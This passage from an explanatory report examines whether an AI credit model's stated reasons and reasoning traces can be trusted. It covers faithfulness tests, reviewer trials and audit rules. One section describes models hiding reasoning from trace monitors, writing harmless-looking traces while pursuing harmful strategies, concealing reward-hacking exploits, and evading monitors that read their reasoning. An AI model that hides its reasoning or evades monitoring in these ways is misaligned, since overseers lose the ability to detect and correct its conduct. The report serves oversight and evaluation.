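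These rates sound worse than they are. There are 816 ways to choose three facts out of 18, so a model choosing at random would leave out a stronger fact almost every time, ties aside. The prompts contained only three or four kinds of risk, so there was little to omit. The three cited facts also had about the same average necessity as the three strongest uncited ones, 0.584 against 0.561. The models therefore chose much better than chance, but they usually left out three facts that were just as strong.

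Within each list, Pawar and colleagues measured how well the stated order matched the scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The averages were 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency in the adviser task, and 0.431 and 0.580 in the prompt task. Results for individual models ranged from 0.014 to 0.755. In the prompt task, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, perhaps because such attempts seem more serious, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

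When GPT-5.4 recommended advisers without reasoning, 76% of its responses omitted a fact with a higher sufficiency score than one it cited. This share fell to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the order of the cited facts did not improve steadily.

The applicant with the misreported card balances shows why the lender would need to test facts together as well as use both scores. If the language model used the same points as the old model, changing her balances or her short history would reverse the decline, so each would have a necessity score of 1. The late payment and the inquiries would each score 0. All four facts would score 0 for sufficiency, because none is enough for a decline alone. The lender's own test holds a whole set of stated facts fixed, so it can show that three of them together are enough.

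Pawar and colleagues list several limits. The clients and prompts were synthetic, and the scores depend on how much the researchers change a fact. In the prompt task, the first-cited risk had a necessity score of 0.706 when they replaced it with a different kind of risk, but 0.311 when they only reworded it. A one-point change in the risk rating counted as much as a large one. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were good, or whether the explanations helped anyone make a better decision. The models also had to choose their reasons from a fixed list. When they could use their own words, most of the wording in each position changed between runs, so the lender should probably require fixed names for its reasons too.

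### The case for reading traces anyway

A trace can be useful without being complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. To separate the two, it generates many traces for the same question and scores a model on whether at least one mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model's score approached 90% with 16 traces, though two others stayed below 50%. When the hints were data tags or visual marks, extra traces made little difference, which is harder to explain by incompleteness alone.

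This is a fair point about what causes the omissions, but it doesn't help the reviewer much. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 independent traces did, but the reviewer normally has one trace.

Barez and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of traces, also distinguish between failures. They consider a trace that rationalises a hinted answer actively misleading, and the triangle trace partially useful. They consider a trace that omits a mental shortcut useful if someone validates it.

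The opposing case is stronger when a person or a second model only has to look for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Monitorability is how well someone can identify a particular aspect of what a model does, such as whether it will cause harm. A monitor needs the trace to include enough of the relevant factors behind a decision, but not every factor.

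*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues, among others, which found that traces tend to be faithful if the model needs them to perform well, as it does when a task is too hard to do without writing. A model can easily leave out a hint such as "the answer is C" because the hint takes no work to use. But if the lender's model has to reconstruct an applicant's income from two years of bank statements, it may have to write down the monthly totals, and a reviewer could then find the month in which it counted a refund as salary. Similarly, a reviewer could find evidence of a complicated fraud in the trace if the model could not plan the fraud without writing.

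*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, measures this by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that reading a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

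### How training can spoil a trace

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Suppose the lender's supplier rewards the model for predicting repayment and deducts points when a trace mentions the applicant's postal code. The model can avoid the deduction either by ignoring the postal code or by using it without mentioning it. If the postal code helps to predict repayment, using it without mentioning it earns a higher reward, so training may favour that behaviour. This would remove the postal code from the traces without changing the decisions.

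Barez and colleagues recount that when Baker and colleagues made a trace monitor's verdict part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out harmful strategies. Asking people to rate how reasonable a trace sounds could have a similar effect, because the raters can't see what the trace leaves out.

Developers can also grade traces by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had done so during reinforcement learning, and it looked for signs that this had made the traces harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence that monitoring had not become harder, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. A lender buying a model could not discover such an accident by reading the traces, but it could ask the supplier whether any part of the reward depended on them.

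Reasoning traces can be unfaithful even when training does not directly reward or penalise their content. In Anthropic's 2025 study, rewarding models only for correct results made their traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high reward, fewer than 2% of the traces mentioned the exploit, even though the models were not penalised for mentioning it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports the study's conclusion that monitoring traces can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

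Training can also make a model's account of its reasoning more faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not. *CRoS* reports that rewarding traces that affect the answer improved accuracy and made the reasoning more faithful. But when Tanneru and colleagues tried to steer models towards faithful traces, the models often went back to plausible but unfaithful ones on complex problems. Rewarding faithfulness also requires a measure of it, and a model could learn to score well on that measure without becoming more faithful.

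Recent models have become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that in some tests the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

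*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons to expect this to continue. The OpenAI study measured how well models solve problems without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that are better at predicting text in their initial training reason better without a trace, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The argument that a model must write down its reasoning on hard tasks will then apply to fewer tasks, because fewer will be hard for it.

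### What a deployer can infer

When the stakes are low, such as when the lender's model sorts customers' emails by department, staff can use the trace as a working guess about why an email went to the wrong place. If the guess is wrong, they lose a few minutes. But before changing the model's instructions because of one trace, they should check that the change helps.

If a personal-loan model's trace cites card balances that the applicant's bank statement contradicts, or shows that the model deferred to a branch manager's note, the reviewer has good reason to return the file. A trace without such problems is weaker evidence that the decision was sound. Its strength depends on the acknowledgement rate, which is how often the model's traces acknowledge notes that influenced its decisions. The lender should measure this rate by planting notes in its own files, and measure it again when the supplier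 changes the model. Before the lender puts the model's stated reasons in a refusal letter, it should rerun the file with the facts they cite changed, and again with those facts fixed while others vary. If the reasons fail these tests, the lender must not send them, even if they sound sensible.

When a model recommends drug doses or can move a company's money by itself, a dangerous plan in its reasoning trace is reason enough to stop it. Finding no such plan should count for very little unless tests of that version of the model, on that task, have found that it cannot do the harmful thing without writing about it. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of harm tested. The hospital or company needs other grounds for letting the model act, such as its measured error rate on similar cases or a limit on the dose or payment it can approve.

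## Testing what an explanation does to its reader

Even if rerunning the model always confirms the reasons in a notice, the reviewer who reads them may make the same mistakes as before. The lender's second requirement is that reviewers find a minimum number of wrong declines, which it can test only by watching them decide. People can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so asking reviewers whether the explanations help can't replace this test, although it would cost much less.

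In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a pattern was missing a panel they had to work out. Participants first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their own answer after each.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
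| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All the improvement in readers' accuracy came from seeing the model's answer, while their confidence rose only after they read the explanation. Anyone who measured only confidence would have thought the explanations worked.

### Setting up the trial

The lender needs at least three groups of reviewers. The first decides each case from the file alone, the second also sees the model's output, and the third sees the explanation as well. The difference in results between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, the lender would credit the explanation with whatever reviewers gained from the output itself.

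The cases must include outputs that the lender knows are wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a trial in which all the advice was correct, and acknowledges this as a limitation. In such a trial, anything that makes people follow the advice more often looks like an improvement.

The lender can get wrong outputs for the trial in two ways. It can take the files of borrowers who repaid and enter false card balances until the model declines them. It can also use the files of people whom the model declined but who received a loan anyway, as part of a random sample, and repaid it. These files are accurate, but the model misjudged the borrowers. The trial should include both kinds of error, because an explanation may help a reader spot a false balance but not a misjudgement.

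Reviewers can accept a wrong output (overreliance) or reject a correct one (underreliance), and the lender should score these mistakes separately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of wrong outputs that people accept. Overall accuracy can hide a large change in either mistake. If one output in ten is wrong, a rise in overreliance from 70% to 90% lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points, and a slight drop in underreliance could offset that.

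People sometimes agree with a wrong output without having seen it. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will agree with about half of the wrong outputs, which is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits. The group that works alone shows how often this agreement happens without the model. If those reviewers decline 40% of the applicants the model wrongly declined, and reviewers who see the output decline 70%, then 30 percentage points of the overreliance come from seeing the output.

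A fourth group could receive fake explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the factors and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians who read them. If the lender's reviewers accepted as many outputs with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. Random highlighting had a similar effect in the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews.

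### How many judgements the lender needs

Suppose reviewers who see only the output accept 70% of wrong declines, and the lender hopes that explanations will lower this to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard multipliers for those two chances are 0.84 and 1.96, so each group has to make

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

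judgements of wrong declines. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the lender should plan for about 355. To detect a fall from 70% to only 65%, it would need nearly four times as many.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent. They are not if each reviewer makes several, because some reviewers accept almost everything and others are suspicious of everything. To allow for this, the lender multiplies the number by

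1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgements per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 to 1. With ten judgements each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each group then needs 994 judgements, or about 100 reviewers instead of 36.

Only judgements of wrong outputs count towards these totals. At the lender's usual error rate of one in ten, a reviewer would have to read 100 files to see ten errors. Researchers therefore often include more errors than people would see in practice. In most of Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the outputs were wrong, and in Cohen and colleagues' later experiments, 40% were. Reviewers who keep finding errors may become warier than they would be at work, so the lender could get better results in the trial than in practice.

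A lender with few reviewers can test the same people under every condition. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's output and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came one after another, practice could account for some of it. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

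### Highlights, heatmaps and mazes

The experiments that shaped this debate date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used simple explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, whereas in earlier experiments the model had often been far more accurate. In one earlier experiment, people spotted 51% of deceptive reviews alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model scored 87%. An explanation that only made people follow the model more often would have raised their accuracy in that experiment.

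Bansal and colleagues tested whether adding explanations helps people more than showing only the model's answer and its confidence. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and its confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the study's three tasks.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations led people to accept more of the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people given explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to see, so they may have learned to ignore the model. Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 57% found the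 model's help useful when it gave only its confidence, compared with 70% with the most popular kind of explanation.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from a model with a systematic fault. In their randomised trial, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed by this many percentage points:

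| Model | Output only | Output and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. Clinicians could therefore see that something was wrong, but only after working out that a highlighted bone meant the model was relying on age. The heatmaps' benefit with biased models was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have prevented none of the harm or more than half of it.

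Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that explanations often fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in large ones, which are tiring to solve but easy to check once the route is drawn. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced overreliance.

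This is good evidence that people check an explanation when checking is worth their effort. But the experimenters made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The case of the applicant with the misreported card balances is similar, because the reviewer can compare the stated balances with a bank statement. If the model misjudges someone whose file is accurate, the explanation contains no such mistake for the reviewer to notice.

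### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation of anything and make it as persuasive as its user likes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

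The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis found that they accepted more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. The extremely persuasive version did not raise acceptance further, perhaps because people found it exaggerated, but it slowed them down. A lender therefore can't prevent overreliance just by telling its model to write in a neutral tone.

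The experiment was too small to determine how much overreliance changed. Each person judged 20 predictions, of which about six were wrong, so the 80 people in each explanation group made about 480 judgements of wrong predictions. If ρ were 0.2 again, those judgements would be equivalent to only 240 independent ones, fewer than the 355 needed to detect a change of ten points reliably.

Cohen and colleagues found that the value of a language model's explanations depended on the task. In a later experiment, they gave visual puzzles to 100 new people in five groups. Accuracy was 24.6% without a model and between 53.5% and 60.5% with one, and no kind of explanation was significantly better than the model's answer alone. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers. Those who instead saw the probability the model assigned to each option corrected 37.5%, though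 the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

On LSAT questions, the language model's explanations were clearly the best. This experiment had 80 participants, and the model, ChatGPT-5, was right on six questions out of ten:

| Shown with the model's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
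| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. The results of the two tasks may have differed because a reader can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected no more than half of the model's mistakes.

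Doctors have also made more accurate diagnoses when shown a language model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

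Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot errors. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the model support this only in part:

| Format | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

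(The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.) Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no more than those who saw only the diagnosis. They did better than the diagnosis-only group partly because they followed correct advice more often and partly because they got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

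Showing readers a list of alternatives may not make them think harder. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

Like the older experiments, these newer ones show that an explanation does not reliably improve decisions, even when it changes how often people follow the model. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about explanations based on features and rules. The LSAT result shows that the right explanation can do much better, so a lender has to test its own explanations on its own kind of decision.

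### A persuasive explanation in the lender's accounts

Suppose the lender has a language model write its explanations, and they are persuasive but inaccurate. Reviewers rescue only 10 wrongly declined applicants and overturn 2 correct declines. With the costs used earlier for rescues, mistaken overturns and reviewers' time, the month's result is

20,000 − 10,000 − 30,000 = −20,000.

The lender would do better not to review anything:

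| What reviewers see | Wrong declines upheld (of 100) | Correct declines overturned (of 900) | Decisions that are right | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Output only | 70 | 20 | 91.0% | −70,000 |
| Output and helpful explanation | 40 | 9 | 95.1% | 45,000 |
| Output and persuasive, inaccurate explanation | 90 | 2 | 90.8% | −20,000 |

The persuasive explanations raise overreliance from 70% to 90% but lower the share of correct decisions only from 91.0% to 90.8%, so they seem almost harmless by that measure alone.

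Compared with showing the output alone, the persuasive explanations save the lender 50,000 a month, because reviewers who believe them seldom overturn a correct decline. A lender that made only this comparison would keep them, even though they leave 20 more applicants a month wrongly declined. If each of those applicants loses 3,000, as assumed earlier, and the calculation includes that loss, review with the output alone gains more, at 20,000 a month compared with 10,000 for review with the persuasive explanations.

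A supplier that chose its explanations by how convincing reviewers found them could easily end up with such a model without intending to. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens, Hinns and colleagues in which general users found a written story based on SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. The stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not change how often people agreed with it.

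### The prediction test

When a trial finds no benefit, the lender needs to know whether reviewers misunderstood the explanation or understood it and still made the wrong decision. A prediction test can help separate the two. Each reviewer in one group reads the explanation of one decision, then predicts what the model will decide on a new or altered file. The lender compares her prediction with the model's actual output, whether or not that output is right. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation, and the difference between the groups' scores measures how much the explanation helped reviewers predict the model's decisions. About half the test files should be ones the model approves, or a reviewer could score well by always answering "decline".

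A reader can draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. According to the applicant's three-fact explanation, her short credit history, high card balances and late payment are together enough for a decline. A reviewer may wrongly conclude that all three are also necessary, so that removing any one of them would get her the loan. Removing the high balances would, since her risk score would fall from 9.5 to 5.5, below the cut-off of 6. Removing the late payment would lower the score only to 6.5, and the model would still decline her.

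*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), by Xuan and colleagues, reports a study of 200 people who inferred information that the explanations did not contain, and were overconfident when they were wrong. This over-reading was especially common with the explanations that people understood most easily, including a decision surface, which is a chart of the model's output across a range of inputs. The chart shows what the model will decide, but not why the model draws its boundary where it does, or whether the boundary is sensible.

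The lender's test should therefore include questions that the explanation can't answer, offer "the explanation doesn't say" as an option, and ask reviewers how sure they are. If many reviewers confidently answered that removing the late payment would reverse the decline, the lender would know which sentence to rewrite. Experts need the test too, since they often misunderstood AI explanations in two studies cited in *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

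A test of whether people can predict a model's output can't replace the full trial. Bansal and colleagues warn that such tests may lead to the wrong conclusion about which explanation improves decisions. A reviewer who has learned that the model always penalises short credit histories can predict its declines very well, but she may still not know which applicants with short histories would repay.

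### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own decision before they see the model's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that force people to think, such as making them wait for an explanation. People accepted fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer correct ones. They performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that used a satisfaction survey to choose a version would probably pick the wrong one.

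Committing to an answer first may also make people stubborn. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the model's answer when it differed from the person's own. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a view, but hardly helped afterwards. When a model is usually right, asking people for an independent answer first can lead them to reject good advice.

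An explanation also takes up reviewers' time. If that raised the cost of each of the lender's 1,000 reviews from 30 to 45, the lender would need eight more rescues a month to cover the increase. If reviewers also overturned three more correct declines, it would need 15 more rescues instead of eight.

Another remedy is to show the evidence against the model's answer. In a pilot experiment, Bansal and colleagues used one colour to highlight words that supported the model's answer and another for words that supported the opposite answer. People followed fewer wrong answers than when they saw only one side, but they did slightly worse overall. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the model was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, because people who doubted the model still had to find the right answer themselves.

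*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes adapting to the reader instead of the model. People would get a supporting explanation only when their trust is low, which is meant to stop them from dismissing good advice without making them more credulous at other times. A lender using this approach would have to estimate each reviewer's trust from case to case.

The lender could also save reviewers' time by having them decide only the uncertain cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the model's answer had stood whenever it was much more confident in one option than in the next, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. But they calculated this from answers they had already collected, and people would have corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, 31.2% instead of 37.5%. Under such a rule, the lender would miss errors that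 make the model confident. The applicant's false balances put her well above the cut-off, so no reviewer would see her file.

When readers infer too much from one explanation, a second may correct the impression. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each makes up for what the other leaves out. In addition to the applicant's three facts, the lender could state that lower balances would have reversed the decision and that removing the late payment would not. The notice would then take longer to read, and a reviewer with a few minutes might skip part of it.

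Making each claim easy to check has the best evidence behind it, for the errors that checking can catch. The lender could show the card balance the model used next to the balance on the latest statement and mark any difference in colour, much as the maze path changed colour at a wall. Reviewers could then find a false entry in seconds. The lender would pay mostly for obtaining and matching the documents, and could compare that cost with the 2,000 it gains from each extra rescue.

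Marking the differences in colour would not help an applicant whose balances are correct but whom the model misjudged. It might even harm her if reviewers came to treat an unmarked file as free of errors. In its trial, the lender should therefore report overreliance separately for the two kinds of wrong decline. If the marks reduced overreliance from 70% to 20% for files with a false entry but raised it from 70% to 85% for accurate files, reviewers would correct more wrong declines overall only if false entries caused more than about a quarter of them.

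## Choosing to act, review, restrict or refuse

The lender now knows how often the reasons in its notices are correct, how many wrong declines reviewers find using the notices, and roughly how many declines were wrong in total. It still has to decide what to do when the model declines someone.

The lender can act on the decline by sending the refusal, send the file to a reviewer, use the model only within narrower limits, or not use it at all. To choose, the lender reads the rule below from the top and stops at the first row that fits the results. The 5% limit is the largest share of notices that may fail the lender's requirement, and the cap is the largest share of declines the lender will allow to be wrong.

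| Outcome | Results that lead to it | Who may sign an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the model | The lender cannot give applicants the reasons the law requires, or has found that more than 5% of notices fail in every use it has tested, or cannot get wrong declines below its cap even with review | Nobody, if the law is the obstacle; otherwise the board |
| Act within narrower limits | The lender has not settled whether fewer than 5% of notices fail, or has settled it only for some loans or applicants | The head of model risk, for three months |
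| Send to a reviewer | Fewer than 5% of notices fail, and reviewers rescue enough people to justify the cost (38 a month if they overturn nine correct declines) | The head of model risk, for three months |
| Act | Fewer than 5% of notices fail, reviewers would not rescue enough people, and wrong declines are below the cap | No exception needed |

In the last row, the lender drops human review when reviewers are bad at it, because such review costs the lender more than it gains. Applicants keep any legal right to ask for human review.

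An exception lets the lender use the model more freely than its results allow, so nobody whose bonus depends on loan volume should sign one. The FSB's June draft similarly assigns the monitoring of a model to staff who did not build it. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss banking-law commentary, advises banks to record why they granted each exemption and how they reduced the risk. A reviewer should not need a signature to treat a file more cautiously than the rule requires.

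### Twelve failures in 300

The lender tests each notice automatically before sending it, but the software can't check whether the wording matches the facts it picked. A validator therefore reads a random sample of 300 of the month's 1,000 notices and reruns the model several thousand times on each file. Twelve of the 300 (4%) fail. A manager might conclude that the lender has met its 5% limit.

Another 300 notices would probably have given a different figure. The 95% interval gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably consistent with the sample. One standard formula for it is

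[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. It includes 5%, so the lender has not shown that it meets the limit or that it breaches it. If exactly 5% of all notices were bad, a sample of 300 would contain 12 or fewer failures about 26% of the time. The whole interval falls below 5% only if seven or fewer of the 300 notices fail.

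For now the second row of the rule applies, so the lender should restrict the model, for example to small loans, and find out what caused the 12 failures. It could check the other 700 notices and learn that month's rate exactly, but it would still be uncertain about the next month's. Simply drawing a larger sample could take a long time:

| True share of notices that fail | Notices needed for about an 80% chance of showing it is below 5% |
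|---|---|
| 4% | 3,500 |
| 3% | 820 |
| 2% | 350 |

If the true rate is 4%, the validator would have to read three and a half months of notices. If the lender finds and fixes a fault that causes half the failures, 350 new notices will probably be enough. The lender should set the sample size in advance and leave out the original 300 notices, because they came from the faulty version.

### How the decision goes wrong

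A good average can hide a bad subgroup. Suppose 30 of the 300 notices went to people with short credit histories:

| Applicants | Notices that failed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| Everyone else | 3 of 270 | 1.1% | 0.4% to 3.2% |

The sample was inconclusive for applicants overall, but it is conclusive for each of the two groups. The lender can keep using the model for most applicants but has to stop relying on it for people with short histories. Someone has to sort the failures by group to see the problem. The lender should choose the groups before the audit, because if it tries 20 groups afterwards, one may well look bad by chance.

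A manager who dislikes this result might propose raising the limit to 7%. The audit would then pass even though no notice had improved. An outsider can spot this because the new limit was set after the audit and is just above its result. In its draft, the FSB prefers thresholds that firms set before they see any outputs, though it also expects firms to review them periodically.

A model update can make a notice false without changing the decision. The notice for the applicant with the misreported card balances cites three facts, including her late payment, that add up to 7 points, above the cut-off of 6. If the supplier cuts the points for a late payment from 3 to 1.5, her full score falls from 9.5 to 8 and the model still declines her. But the three cited facts now add up to only 5.5, which is no longer enough to decline her. To catch this, a lender would have to check its old notices against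 the new model, as well as checking whether its decisions had stayed the same.

The fourth mistake is to treat a faithful explanation as proof that the decision was right. Suppose 96% of notices pass the faithfulness test, whether the decline was right or wrong. Then 864 of the 900 correct declines pass, and so do 96 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 960 that pass, 10% are wrong, the same share as before the test. A sign of this mistake is a reviewer's note that upholds a decline because its explanation passed. A reviewer who has checked the decision can point to something outside the model, such as a bank statement.

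### When to retest

Some rules require firms to follow a set process when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change when an AI model updates itself. The lender could define a change by its effects. It would keep a fixed set of old files, run them through each new version, and compare the decisions and the reasons. If either differed, it would repeat the full tests before using the new version. If the model learned continuously, the lender would have to freeze it between tests so that the results still applied to the model in use.

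The fixed files cannot show a change in who applies. When interest rates rise, for example, more applicants may have large debts, and an explanation that held in 96% of realistic redraws may hold in fewer. In its draft, the FSB tells firms to adjust their testing after changes to a model or its data and after significant changes in real-world conditions. The lender should also retest after changing the explanation software, the wording of its notices or the screen that reviewers use, and at least once a year even if it knows of no change.

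### What can stand in for an explanation

When explanations fall short, the lender can add compensating controls. The FSB's draft lists stricter limits on use, comparison with other models, stress tests, better data governance, more validation and closer human scrutiny. According to DIGIT, the final version still recommends extra controls where transparency is limited. Some of these controls supply part of the missing knowledge, while others only limit the damage:

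| Control | What the lender might do | What it learns | What harm it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Use the model only for loans under 5,000 | Nothing | The size of each mistake |
| Simpler model for comparison | Score every file with a decision tree as well | Which declines the tree would have approved | None, until someone reviews those files |
| Stress tests | Rerun old files with incomes cut by a fifth | Where the model starts to behave strangely | None, until someone restricts its use |
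| Monitoring | Lend to a random sample of declined applicants | How many declines were wrong, months later | Later mistakes |
| Automatic shut-off | Stop the model if it declines more than 80 people in a day | That something has changed | Mistakes after it stops |

The comparison model is useful only if it can produce a different result for the right reasons. A decision tree that used the same credit report would also decline the applicant with the false balances. A model that used her bank statements might approve her and so help a reviewer find the error. The FSB's draft likewise says comparison helps most when the other model uses different data or methods.

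An automatic shut-off detects sudden failures better than gradual ones. The lender declines about 50 people each working day, and ordinary variation would almost never push the daily count past 80. A fault that added five wrong declines a day would double the lender's errors but still seldom trigger the shut-off. The lender also needs another way to make decisions once the model stops. The FSB's draft describes switches that gradually hand work back to people, as well as switches that stop a system completely.

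These controls may justify using a model that the lender understands poorly, but they can't make a false notice true or give applicants the explanation that the law requires. According to the FSB's draft, such controls may in many cases be only temporary, until the firm can deal with the underlying problem. The lender should therefore give each control an end date, or it may go on using an inadequate explanation indefinitely.

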